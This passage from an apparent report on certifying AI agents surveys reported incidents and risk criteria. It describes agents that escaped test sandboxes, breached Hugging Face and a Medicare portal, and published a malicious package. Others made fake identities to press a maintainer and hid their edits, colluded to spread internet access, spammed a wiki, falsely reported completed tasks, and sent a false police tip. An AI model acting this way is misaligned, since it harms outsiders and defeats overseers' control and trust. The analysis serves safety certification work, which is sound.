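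Hugging Face caught the intrusion but could not tell whose agent was behind it. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. A certifier should therefore ask how the applicant's organisation handles warnings and who can stop the agent when one arrives.

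In an Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine as part of a capability evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the incident to the early morning of 19 June. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

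OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and written a small test file to the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The company sent this notice 84 days after the event to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it until the next day.

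Whether this was a break-in is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. He suggests that the files on the server could have been chart images, which the portal created for every chart request. But OpenAI's email describes a way to make the server carry out instructions, which goes beyond reading an open page. Both accounts could be partly right, since a site can be open to everyone without its owner intending visitors to run commands. A list of permitted websites would not settle the matter, so the envelope also needs a rule for what the agent does when a site refuses its request.

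### Taking a real system for a test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left the machines online. The models therefore treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

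In four of the runs, a model called Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact. In another run, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 had not targeted the company, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to reach more of its systems.

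The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison, because the three models faced different scenarios.

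A developer at an ordinary business could make a similar mistake by telling the purchasing agent that it is working on a practice copy of a marketplace and then connecting it to the live one, where it orders 40 washing machines. Telling an agent that it is in a test is a poor safeguard because the statement can be wrong, and it may then make the agent less careful. The affected companies may also fail to notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had detected the activity, so a certifier cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that nothing happened.

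### Costs left with strangers

An agent can also burden outsiders without breaking into anything. In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web-retrieval tasks found that they could write to DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers, and used it as a message board. Their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

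A moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week, or one every 47 seconds on average, according to a timeline on Simon Willison's weblog. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents used more than ten other websites in this way, and noted that the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

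No single post did much damage, but the moderator had to clean up after a company they had no dealings with, and a score for completed retrieval tasks would not include that work. The purchasing agent could likewise make work for sellers through abandoned reservations and pointless enquiries. If each of its million monthly tasks produced one needless message that took a seller 30 seconds to read, sellers would lose more than 8,000 hours a month. None of this would appear in the company's own accounts, so the certifier needs to count what each task leaves behind.

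### Deception and planted instructions

The clearest case of an agent deceiving someone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions in total on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the worst case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

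AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The institute attributes the deception to the agent's persistence on a hard task, which was made harder in some runs by a faulty prompt that implied there was no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent also deceived people in runs with correct instructions.

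Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the nine runs are not independent results, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

False statements by agents in ordinary use are usually mundane. Arena, a company that compares AI systems, found that agents falsely claimed to have completed a task about 8% of the time, according to The Star's *What are AI agents actually doing?* (2026). One example is an agent that reports creating a file that doesn't exist. Arena's Angelopoulos says the models "lied". If the purchasing agent falsely tells a seller that the money is on its way, the seller may turn down another buyer. A certifier can establish that failure by checking the message against the payment log, without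 deciding whether software can lie.

Hijacking works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the page it is reading as text. An attacker can write a product listing that contains an order to the agent, and the agent may obey it. The AISI agent planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up, and it sent people files intended to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A hijacked purchasing agent could pass the planted text on to every seller it writes to, spreading the attack to people who never saw the original listing. Filters might stop some of these attacks, and tight permissions, such as a single-use card number, limit the damage from the rest.

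### Incidents in testing and in ordinary use

In all four incidents, at Hugging Face, on PyPI, in the open-source project and at the Medicare portal, the agents were working for people who were testing them. Most were told to attack something, and none had the full set of safeguards found in public products. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. In a separate notice about tests by AISI and other outside evaluators, OpenAI also described conditions that did not reflect ordinary deployment. It would therefore be wrong to apply a figure such as ten runs in 122 to a shopping agent.

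The incidents are still useful evidence for a certifier because the agents that used the Medicare portal and the German wiki were looking up information, as many commercial agents do. Martin reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found agents using real attack techniques on several websites, including a university's digital library, during "mundane data retrieval tasks". OpenAI responded that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of a public model, so its conduct may overstate the risk from one. But the companies that say normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents also sell the models, so an applicant who relies on this claim should demonstrate it by running the same scenario with the safeguards on.

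Hugging Face would have had to deal with the same intrusion whether OpenAI was testing its agents or selling them. Certification before deployment comes too late to protect outsiders during testing, so the certifier should also examine how the applicant keeps its test agents away from the public.

### When several agents meet

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also identifies seven risk factors, including network effects, destabilising dynamics and selection pressures. Conflict is normal in a marketplace, where rival buyers are supposed to compete, and concerns a certifier mainly when it affects people other than the competitors. Congestion, cascades and identical errors deserve separate entries because each requires different evidence.

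Miscoordination occurred even among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One complained on their message board that the others' constant status updates were blocking its work and that they had ignored its requests to pause. The confusion may have helped Hugging Face, but on a marketplace it would probably hurt sellers. Two members of a household might each send an agent to buy a washing machine, and both agents might reserve one before either learns of the other. One seller would then have to cancel the sale and advertise again.

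Agents can collude without communicating. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations. Pricing software can produce this result if each station's program quickly matches any price cut by its neighbour. A cut then wins few extra customers, so both programs can settle on a higher price without any agreement between the owners, and drivers pay more. Purchasing agents could similarly learn not to bid against one another, so a private seller would get less for her washing machine.

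Agents can also cooperate openly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work, with some looking for weaknesses and others for credentials. During AISI's tests, an agent publicly posted messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Neither OpenAI nor AISI had set these agents up to work together in this way. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, addresses the related case of agents that are supposed to cooperate.

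A cascade begins when one agent passes something on to others. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way around some limit. A certifier who tests a single agent will almost certainly not see it happen. If 700 agents try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. If they can share what they find, one success can get all of them past the limit. Internet access spread in roughly this way among OpenAI's agents, which posted their methods on the message board.

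Errors spread in the same way. Some of OpenAI's agents had read in public documents about the test that a correct answer would count only if they had reached it by exploiting the intended weakness, and they told the others. Most already had the correct answer, but some continued to attack Hugging Face for days to meet this condition. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check for it, so they got no credit for the additional work.

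Copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. If 1,000 agents each fail on one day in a hundred and their failures are independent, about ten fail on a typical day, and the marketplace's help desk can cope. If the agents are identical and fail whenever a site changes its date format, there may be 99 days without a failure and then a day on which all 1,000 order the wrong delivery. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, so the certifier cannot tell from an error rate alone which to expect. Anthropic's four runs with Opus 4.7 are a small real example. In each, the agent mistook a real company for the fictional one it was supposed to attack, because the fictional name matched a real web address. None of the four stopped after recognising that the company was real, so having a second copy check the first would not have been much of a safeguard.

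### A thousand compliant agents

Agents that each follow the rules can still cause harm together, most simply through congestion. On 4 July, sustained activity by OpenAI's agents made an internal software service unavailable. Those agents were misusing the service, which belonged to their operator, but agents that break no rules could cause the same kind of outage for outsiders.

Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents depend on one payment service that can answer 200 requests a second. If more than 400 arrive within one second, the service crashes and takes five seconds to restart. Every agent's certificate includes the same sensible rule, which is to wait ten seconds after a failure before retrying and to give up after five retries.

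At noon a brief fault cuts off all 1,000 agents at once. Ten seconds later they all try again, and the service crashes. It restarts at 12:00:15 and sits idle until 12:00:20, when another 1,000 requests crash it again. By 12:00:50 the agents have sent 5,000 retries and completed no purchases, and people trying to pay by hand have found the service down about half the time. Yet every agent's log shows perfect compliance. If the agents had spread each round of retries evenly over ten seconds, the service would have received 100 requests a second, half of what it can handle.

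Doubling the wait after every failure, a common precaution, would make the agents return less often but still all together. Random waits would spread them out. If each agent picks its moment at random within a ten-second window, the average number of requests in any one second is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. More than 400 requests in one second is then practically impossible.

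But whether this solution works depends on the number of agents. With 5,000 of them, the same window produces an average of 500 requests a second, and the service crashes again. A window of 50 seconds would be long enough, but an agent cannot choose the right window without knowing how many others are waiting. A small trial would not reveal the problem. With 200 agents, even the original rule works, because the service can answer all of them in the first second.

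### What one agent's certificate can say about the mix

A certifier can examine a single agent for some of the properties that make crowds of agents safer, such as waiting a random time, obeying a service that tells it when to return, keeping within message limits and stopping when a site refuses a request. A certificate that requires these properties reduces the risk from every mix of agents that the certified agent joins. It cannot establish that any particular mix is safe, because that also depends on how many agents are present, what the others do and how many share a model.

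Good conduct by some agents may not protect anyone from the rest. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, some of OpenAI's agents "walked away" and declined to take part in the misconduct. If a certifier had examined one of those agents, it might have passed, and the others would still have carried out the attack.

A certifier cannot realistically test every combination of agents. Twenty kinds of agent can form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five, even with only one copy of each. The certifier can instead test a few likely mixes and a few deliberately bad ones, then write the assumptions into the certificate. In the payment example, the certifier could certify the retry rule as safe for up to 1,000 agents on a service of that capacity, but someone would then have to count the agents using it.

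Air traffic control, not an aircraft's certificate, determines how many aircraft may approach a runway at once. On the web, the marketplace or payment service is best placed to do this job, because it receives requests from every company's agents, while each company sees only its own. It could give agents different times to return after an outage, or limit how many use the same model. To do so, it needs to know which requests come from agents and who operates those agents. Hugging Face could not tell either when it was under attack. A certificate for a single agent can at least require the agent to identify itself and its operator.

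## How safe an agent must be

A certifier who required that an agent never harm anyone would approve no agents. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes absolute safety, which allows no risk, from relative safety, which allows a sufficiently low risk. Rules based on zero risk leave developers unsure of their legal position and, at worst, prevent the technology from being deployed at all.

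The certifier therefore needs an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance that the evidence must show before approval. It can be a fixed limit, a comparison with a person, a duty to make every reasonable improvement, or a set of procedures to follow. Most existing regimes combine these.

### A fixed limit

Civil aviation regulators base the probability they will accept for a failure on its severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of airliners, sorts failures into five classes of severity.

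| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
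| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It therefore allowed all the systems together one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an airliner has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance, or 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

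The FAA warns that these figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting one is not enough for approval. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

To use this criterion, an applicant has to measure how often parts fail and work out which combinations of failures are dangerous. This suits pumps and valves, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew mistakes. For complex software, it accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of setting, checking and testing requirements that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse. An AI agent is complex software doing work that used to need a person's judgement, so it resembles the parts of aviation that rely least on the numerical criterion.

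Most of the remaining risk falls on passengers and on people on the ground who did not choose to take it. A fixed limit can also protect them poorly, because it ignores what the new system would replace. Suppose the limit for delivery drones is one death per 100 million deliveries, a new drone would cause two, and the vans now doing the job cause five. The regulator would have to reject the drone, even though replacing the vans with it would save lives.

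### As safe as a careful person

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles meant to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, opts for safety equal to that of such drivers rather than higher. This is still stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Participants in the department's workshops accepted the standard more readily once they understood this.

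The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results soon, some regional collision records are unreliable, and some types of road are safer than others. A casualty rate can also be measured only after the vehicles are on the road, which is too late to decide whether to allow them there. The draft instead sets out ten principles, mostly about behaviour, which someone must turn into rules precise enough to test.

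According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), a self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it is statistically safer than a human-driven one. This is usually judged by death rates. The paper recommends counting injuries too, and comparing the car with people driving in similar conditions instead of using a national average.

Whether an agent is judged safe enough can depend on which humans it is compared with. If all drivers cause an average of ten deaths per billion miles, and sober, attentive drivers cause six, an automated car that causes eight is safer than the first group but less safe than the second. Britain's two Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards for comparison: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should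 be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else.

An average can also improve while one group does worse. Imagine that human drivers kill seven car occupants and three pedestrians per billion miles, and that automated cars kill two occupants and five pedestrians. Total deaths fall from ten to seven, but more pedestrians die, and they don't benefit from riding in the car. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists this kind of risk transfer, along with negligence and equity, among the reasons a lower net risk than a human driver's is not enough. One of the draft British principles would require vehicles not to increase risk disproportionately for any group of road users.

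Separate results for each group are therefore useful. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. These are Waymo's own figures for its own fleet, and the department cautions that other operators' results may differ.

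### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates the risk must add a further safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This duty applies even after a system has met a fixed limit. Under this rule, a software company would have to add random delays between its agents' retries even if the agents rarely overloaded anything, because the delays cost almost nothing.

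The FAA takes a similar approach to hidden failures, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main system fails. It wants manufacturers to eliminate significant ones where practical. For the rest, one accepted method is to check often enough that the chance of the fault being present stays at or below one in 1,000. A manufacturer may exceed that figure if the extra checks would mean dismantling complicated equipment between flights, since mechanics could introduce new faults.

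The certifier has to know what each possible safeguard would cost and how much it would help, and most of that information comes from the applicant. The applicant has a reason to exaggerate the cost, because it pays for the safeguards while other people bear the remaining risk.

This criterion fails when a system is both dangerous and expensive to improve. Suppose the purchasing agent cheats one in 500 sellers, taking 200 euros each time, and the only remedy is for an employee to check every task at a cost of 5 euros. Preventing one loss of 200 euros would then cost 2,500 euros. The company could call that grossly disproportionate and keep using the agent without checks, while 2,000 sellers a month lost money. The usual solution is to set a maximum risk that no system may exceed, whatever it costs to meet, which means going back to a fixed limit.

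### Controls and safety cases

A criterion can also specify the work a developer must do instead of the result. The simplest version is a list of required controls, as in AIUC-1, the private standard for agents. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case, in which the developer proposes an acceptable level of risk, justifies it and argues that the product achieves it. An independent assessor examines the argument. The standard does not set a casualty rate that every product must meet. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* cites section 16 of the standard for the considerations that should go into a risk target.

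"Acceptable" here means that an assessor found the argument convincing. This flexibility is useful for products that nobody had in mind when writing the standard, but it makes disagreements more likely. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), guidance from a British working group, is meant to cover autonomous systems in every field, so it relies on terms like "appropriate". Two competent assessors could easily disagree about what is appropriate for an agent that negotiates prices.

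The assessor checks that the controls exist and work, and that the argument is coherent. Anyone harmed by a hazard that nobody thought to include bears the remaining risk. For example, every agent that helped crash the payment service would have passed a checklist that included the ten-second retry rule.

A proposed United Nations regulation on automated driving combines several of these approaches. According to the Department for Transport, it requires a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring in service, and the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. A software agent probably needs a similar mixture, but the measurements it relies on are harder to define for an agent than for a car.

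### Tasks, actions or hours

A rate of harm needs a unit of exposure. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics may use flights, departures or flight hours, and prefers hours because time exposed to a risk relates best to people's lives. But a software agent can do almost any amount of work in an hour, so it could lower its hourly rate of harm by working more slowly.

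Suppose an average purchase takes 40 actions and six minutes. One serious harm per 100,000 tasks then equals one per 4 million actions, or one per 10,000 hours. The figure for actions sounds the most impressive, and the company could double it by splitting each action in two.

Tasks are the best unit for the purchasing agent, because a task corresponds roughly to one dealing with a seller. The company could still count searching, negotiating and paying as three tasks, so the certificate should define a task as everything the agent does from the customer's request until the purchase is delivered or abandoned. The certificate also needs a limit on total harm, because if the agent handled ten times as many tasks with the same rate of harm per task, other users would suffer ten times as many harms.

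### The human comparator

At a million tasks a month, the purchasing agent starts one every 2.6 seconds. No careful and competent shopper works at that speed, but a certifier could still compare the agent with such a shopper task by task. The draft British principles call for data from comparable places and from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey the rules. The equivalent shopper reads the listing, keeps promises to sellers and follows the marketplace's rules. The comparison is reasonable for anything a single shopper can do wrong, such as misleading a seller or paying the wrong person.

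A workforce is a better comparison for the whole service. If a careful buyer can handle 100 purchases a month, the agent does the work of 10,000 buyers. Those buyers would also make mistakes, but mostly different ones at different times, and some would notice a problem and tell the others. A bad update to the agent could ruin nearly 1,400 purchases in an hour. Floods of messages and identical errors therefore need fixed limits, even if the agent is more careful than a person on each task.

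The comparison also requires data about people. Police forces keep imperfect records of road collisions, but probably nobody records how often private buyers mislead sellers or waste their time, so someone would have to study ordinary purchases first.

The standard also depends on how closely a person supervises the agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when someone reviews its work, but unacceptable when its output is the final action.

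### Ranking fraud, lost privacy and wasted time

Aviation's severity classes are about injuries and the crew's ability to cope, so they would put most fraud under "no safety effect". Rabanser and colleagues offer a scale made for agents. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as exposing personal data or charging the wrong amount. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and each task counts at the weight of its worst violation. The safety score is

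1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations).

These weights are close together. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with high-severity violations in 1%. In aviation, by contrast, the permitted probability of a failure falls a hundredfold from each severity class to the next. However, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so an agent cannot make up for rare disasters by being consistent. In their customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare.

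Counts that ignore severity are even harder to interpret. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, 8,340 of 53,100 runs (about 16%) failed a safety criterion. Some failed only because they left no files, which is unlikely to have hurt anyone. Even among runs that met every correctness criterion, about 10% failed a safety criterion.

For the purchasing agent, a certifier could consider how much the victim loses, whether anyone can undo the harm and how many people it affects. An invented scale might look like this:

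| Class | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A needless message | 500 hours of sellers' time a month in total |
| Minor | An abandoned reservation that forces a seller to advertise again | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Serious | A seller loses more than 200 euros for good, or a stranger obtains her home address or bank details | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Severe | One event defrauds or exposes hundreds of people, or puts someone in physical danger | 1 in 1 billion tasks, and never from a single failure |

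Another hundredfold step would have set the last limit at one in 10 million. At full volume, that would allow a severe event every ten months, which seems far too often.

Lost privacy ranks alongside a large theft because the company can repay money but cannot undo the disclosure of an address. Many sellers would care little about the disclosure, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner it could be the worst outcome in the table. Wasted time needs a limit on the total across all sellers because no individual seller loses enough to reach a higher class. The FAA similarly warns that aircraft failures that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

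### One serious harm in 100,000 tasks

The purchasing agent's target is at most one serious harm to other users per 100,000 tasks. At full volume, that allows up to 10 serious harms a month, or 120 a year. The agent and its target are hypothetical, but a real company would have to defend a similar target to the people harmed.

The company could try the method used for Concorde. If careful human buyers caused serious harm in one purchase in 20,000, a target five times as safe would allow one in 100,000. The company could then divide that allowance equally among ten kinds of failure, including deception, hijacking and congestion, so that each could cause one serious harm per million purchases. However, nobody knows the human rate, and choosing the factor of five means deciding how much risk to impose on other people.

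A certifier can check the company's evidence but has no special right to make that decision. An insurer could calculate the compensation for ten harms a month, but that wouldn't show that sellers should have to accept them. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, is the best candidate to decide, after hearing from sellers and marketplaces as well as companies. Many people would still disagree. When an earlier British government consulted on the competent and careful standard for vehicles, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some thought the standard was too low, and others doubted that vehicles could meet it.

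*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when an agent configures a live computer network, the probability that a run damages an existing service should be on the order of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. This target is stricter than the purchasing agent's because it counts any damage, however slight. It comes from the "five nines" (99.999%) reliability used in network practice. Engineers commonly use that figure for the share of time a service is working, so it is weak evidence of how much damage a network's customers would accept from an agent.

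Bracciale and colleagues say that no current system is near this standard. Their own agents damaged nothing, but the trials had at most 20 runs per setup, far too few to demonstrate such a low rate. They attribute the lack of damage mainly to the network, which kept each customer's services separate. A marketplace could similarly protect sellers by hiding their addresses until payment clears.

Even when the total number of harms is well justified, their distribution can be unfair. Suppose eight of the ten monthly harms fall on sellers who write in a second language, who are involved in only 5% of tasks. Their rate is 16 per 100,000 tasks, compared with about 0.2 for everyone else, yet the agent meets its target exactly. The certificate could apply the same limit to each group, which would allow these sellers one serious harm every two months. But to check this, the company would have to find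 out which sellers belong to the group, and some of them may not want it to know.

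## Specifying acceptable behaviour

A limit of one serious harm per 100,000 tasks is of little use until someone has defined which conduct the agent must avoid. A behaviour specification does this by stating what the agent must, may and must not do, precisely enough for an examiner to judge its conduct. People who doubt that anyone can write one for an AI agent often blame its unpredictability, a word that covers four different difficulties, most of which are easier to deal with than they look.

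### Four difficulties that people run together

A system is non-deterministic if it can act differently when given the same instructions in apparently identical circumstances. Non-determinism alone does not make a system hard to specify. For example, an agent that waits a random time before retrying a payment is non-deterministic, but one sentence can specify its behaviour: "Retry at a random moment within the next ten seconds."

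A system is opaque when engineers cannot tell from its inner workings why it acts as it does. A neural network that sorts lists of numbers may be completely opaque, but anyone can state what it should do and check whether it did. Opacity mainly makes failures harder to predict and explain.

A system that learns after release keeps changing after the certifier has examined it. A heating controller that learns a household's habits will behave differently in March than in January, but the requirement to keep the living room between 16 and 23 degrees can stay the same.

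The specification is hard to write for an open-ended setting because the system can face situations that nobody listed in advance. Fisher and colleagues point out that certifiers often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life. These are poor assumptions for a marketplace where any stranger can write anything.

It can be impossible to fully specify the correct behaviour of a network, even if its weights never change and it always gives the same answer to the same input. For example, a network might examine a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels and report whether it shows a pedestrian. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, so nobody can list the right answer for each. A short rule could replace the list, but nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and people disagree about blurred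 figures and faces on posters. Engineers therefore use labelled examples instead of a definition. If no example shows someone pushing a bicycle, the correct answer for such an image remains unstated, and publishing the network's weights would not supply it.

### Why two runs differ

A language-model agent has many sources of variation:

- The model usually picks each word at random from a weighted set of candidates. Operators can switch this off.
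- The provider's computers process requests in groups, and a different grouping can change the rounding of the model's calculations. Regrouping alone altered replies in Usama and Qadir's tests.
- The provider may replace the model with a newer version.
- The agent's memory or earlier messages may put different text in front of the model.
- A tool may respond late, fail or return its results in a different order.
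- Prices change, items sell, and other people and agents do things that the agent has to respond to.

Switching off random word choice therefore leaves most of the variation in place. The chance of variation also grows over a long task. If each of the purchasing agent's 40 actions has a 1% chance of departing from the usual choice, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

Anthropic tries to catch rare abnormal behaviour partly by running evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report. But repeated runs of a shopping task will produce many different sequences of clicks and messages, most of which may be good. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a way to specify business agents, therefore defines a class of acceptable outcomes rather than a fixed answer or sequence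 of steps. The class can include declining to act for a good reason, or passing the matter to a person.

### Prohibitions and the false police tip

A list of prohibitions is the easiest specification to write and often the easiest to check. If an agent may never log in to a website, a single login is enough to fail it, and examiners will seldom disagree about whether one happened. But the agent may still do anything the list's author forgot to prohibit.

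On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms in general. One page had a form for tips, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

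Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page had not described any suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude seemed to be making up example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view. The tip was flagged as spam, so no homicide investigator received it. The police learned of it on 7 October, nine days after Anthropic found it.

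It is unclear whether the model broke its instructions. It did not log in, create an account or buy anything, and it left the fields for a name and contact details blank. The instructions also banned submitting anything destructive. One examiner might call invented evidence destructive because it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Another might pass the run because the model had not deleted or damaged anything. None of the specific bans covered submitting invented evidence, and the only ban broad enough to cover it was vague.

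A ban on all form submissions would be too broad, because a search box is also a form and the purchasing agent cannot buy anything without submitting one. A better rule might cover only forms whose contents reach a person, though the agent would then have to work out which forms those are.

A precise ban can also fail because the agent does not follow it. In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model sent a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Better wording would probably not have prevented either mistake, but software that blocked the submission could have.

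Fisher and colleagues explain that lists like these have gaps because people tend not to write down the "obvious" things that a human operator would know never to do. They also warn that a system can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing useful. For example, an air traffic control system could prevent every conflict between aircraft by grounding them all, so its specification must require a minimum amount of traffic as well as prohibit collisions.

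### A formula for following distance

A formal rule replaces expressions such as "too close" with quantities that a computer can check. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, includes one for the gap between two cars in a lane. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its reaction time and then brakes at no less than some guaranteed rate. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is

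*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

where *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, *v*₂ the speed of the car in front, *t* the reaction time and *a* the greatest acceleration during it. The car behind brakes at *b*₁ or more, and the car in front at *b*₂ or less. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², *b*₁ is 4 m/s² and *b*₂ is 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, and the car in front needs 25 metres to stop. The required gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If *b*₁ is 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the car behind covers only 38.5 metres while braking, and the required gap falls to about 24 metres.

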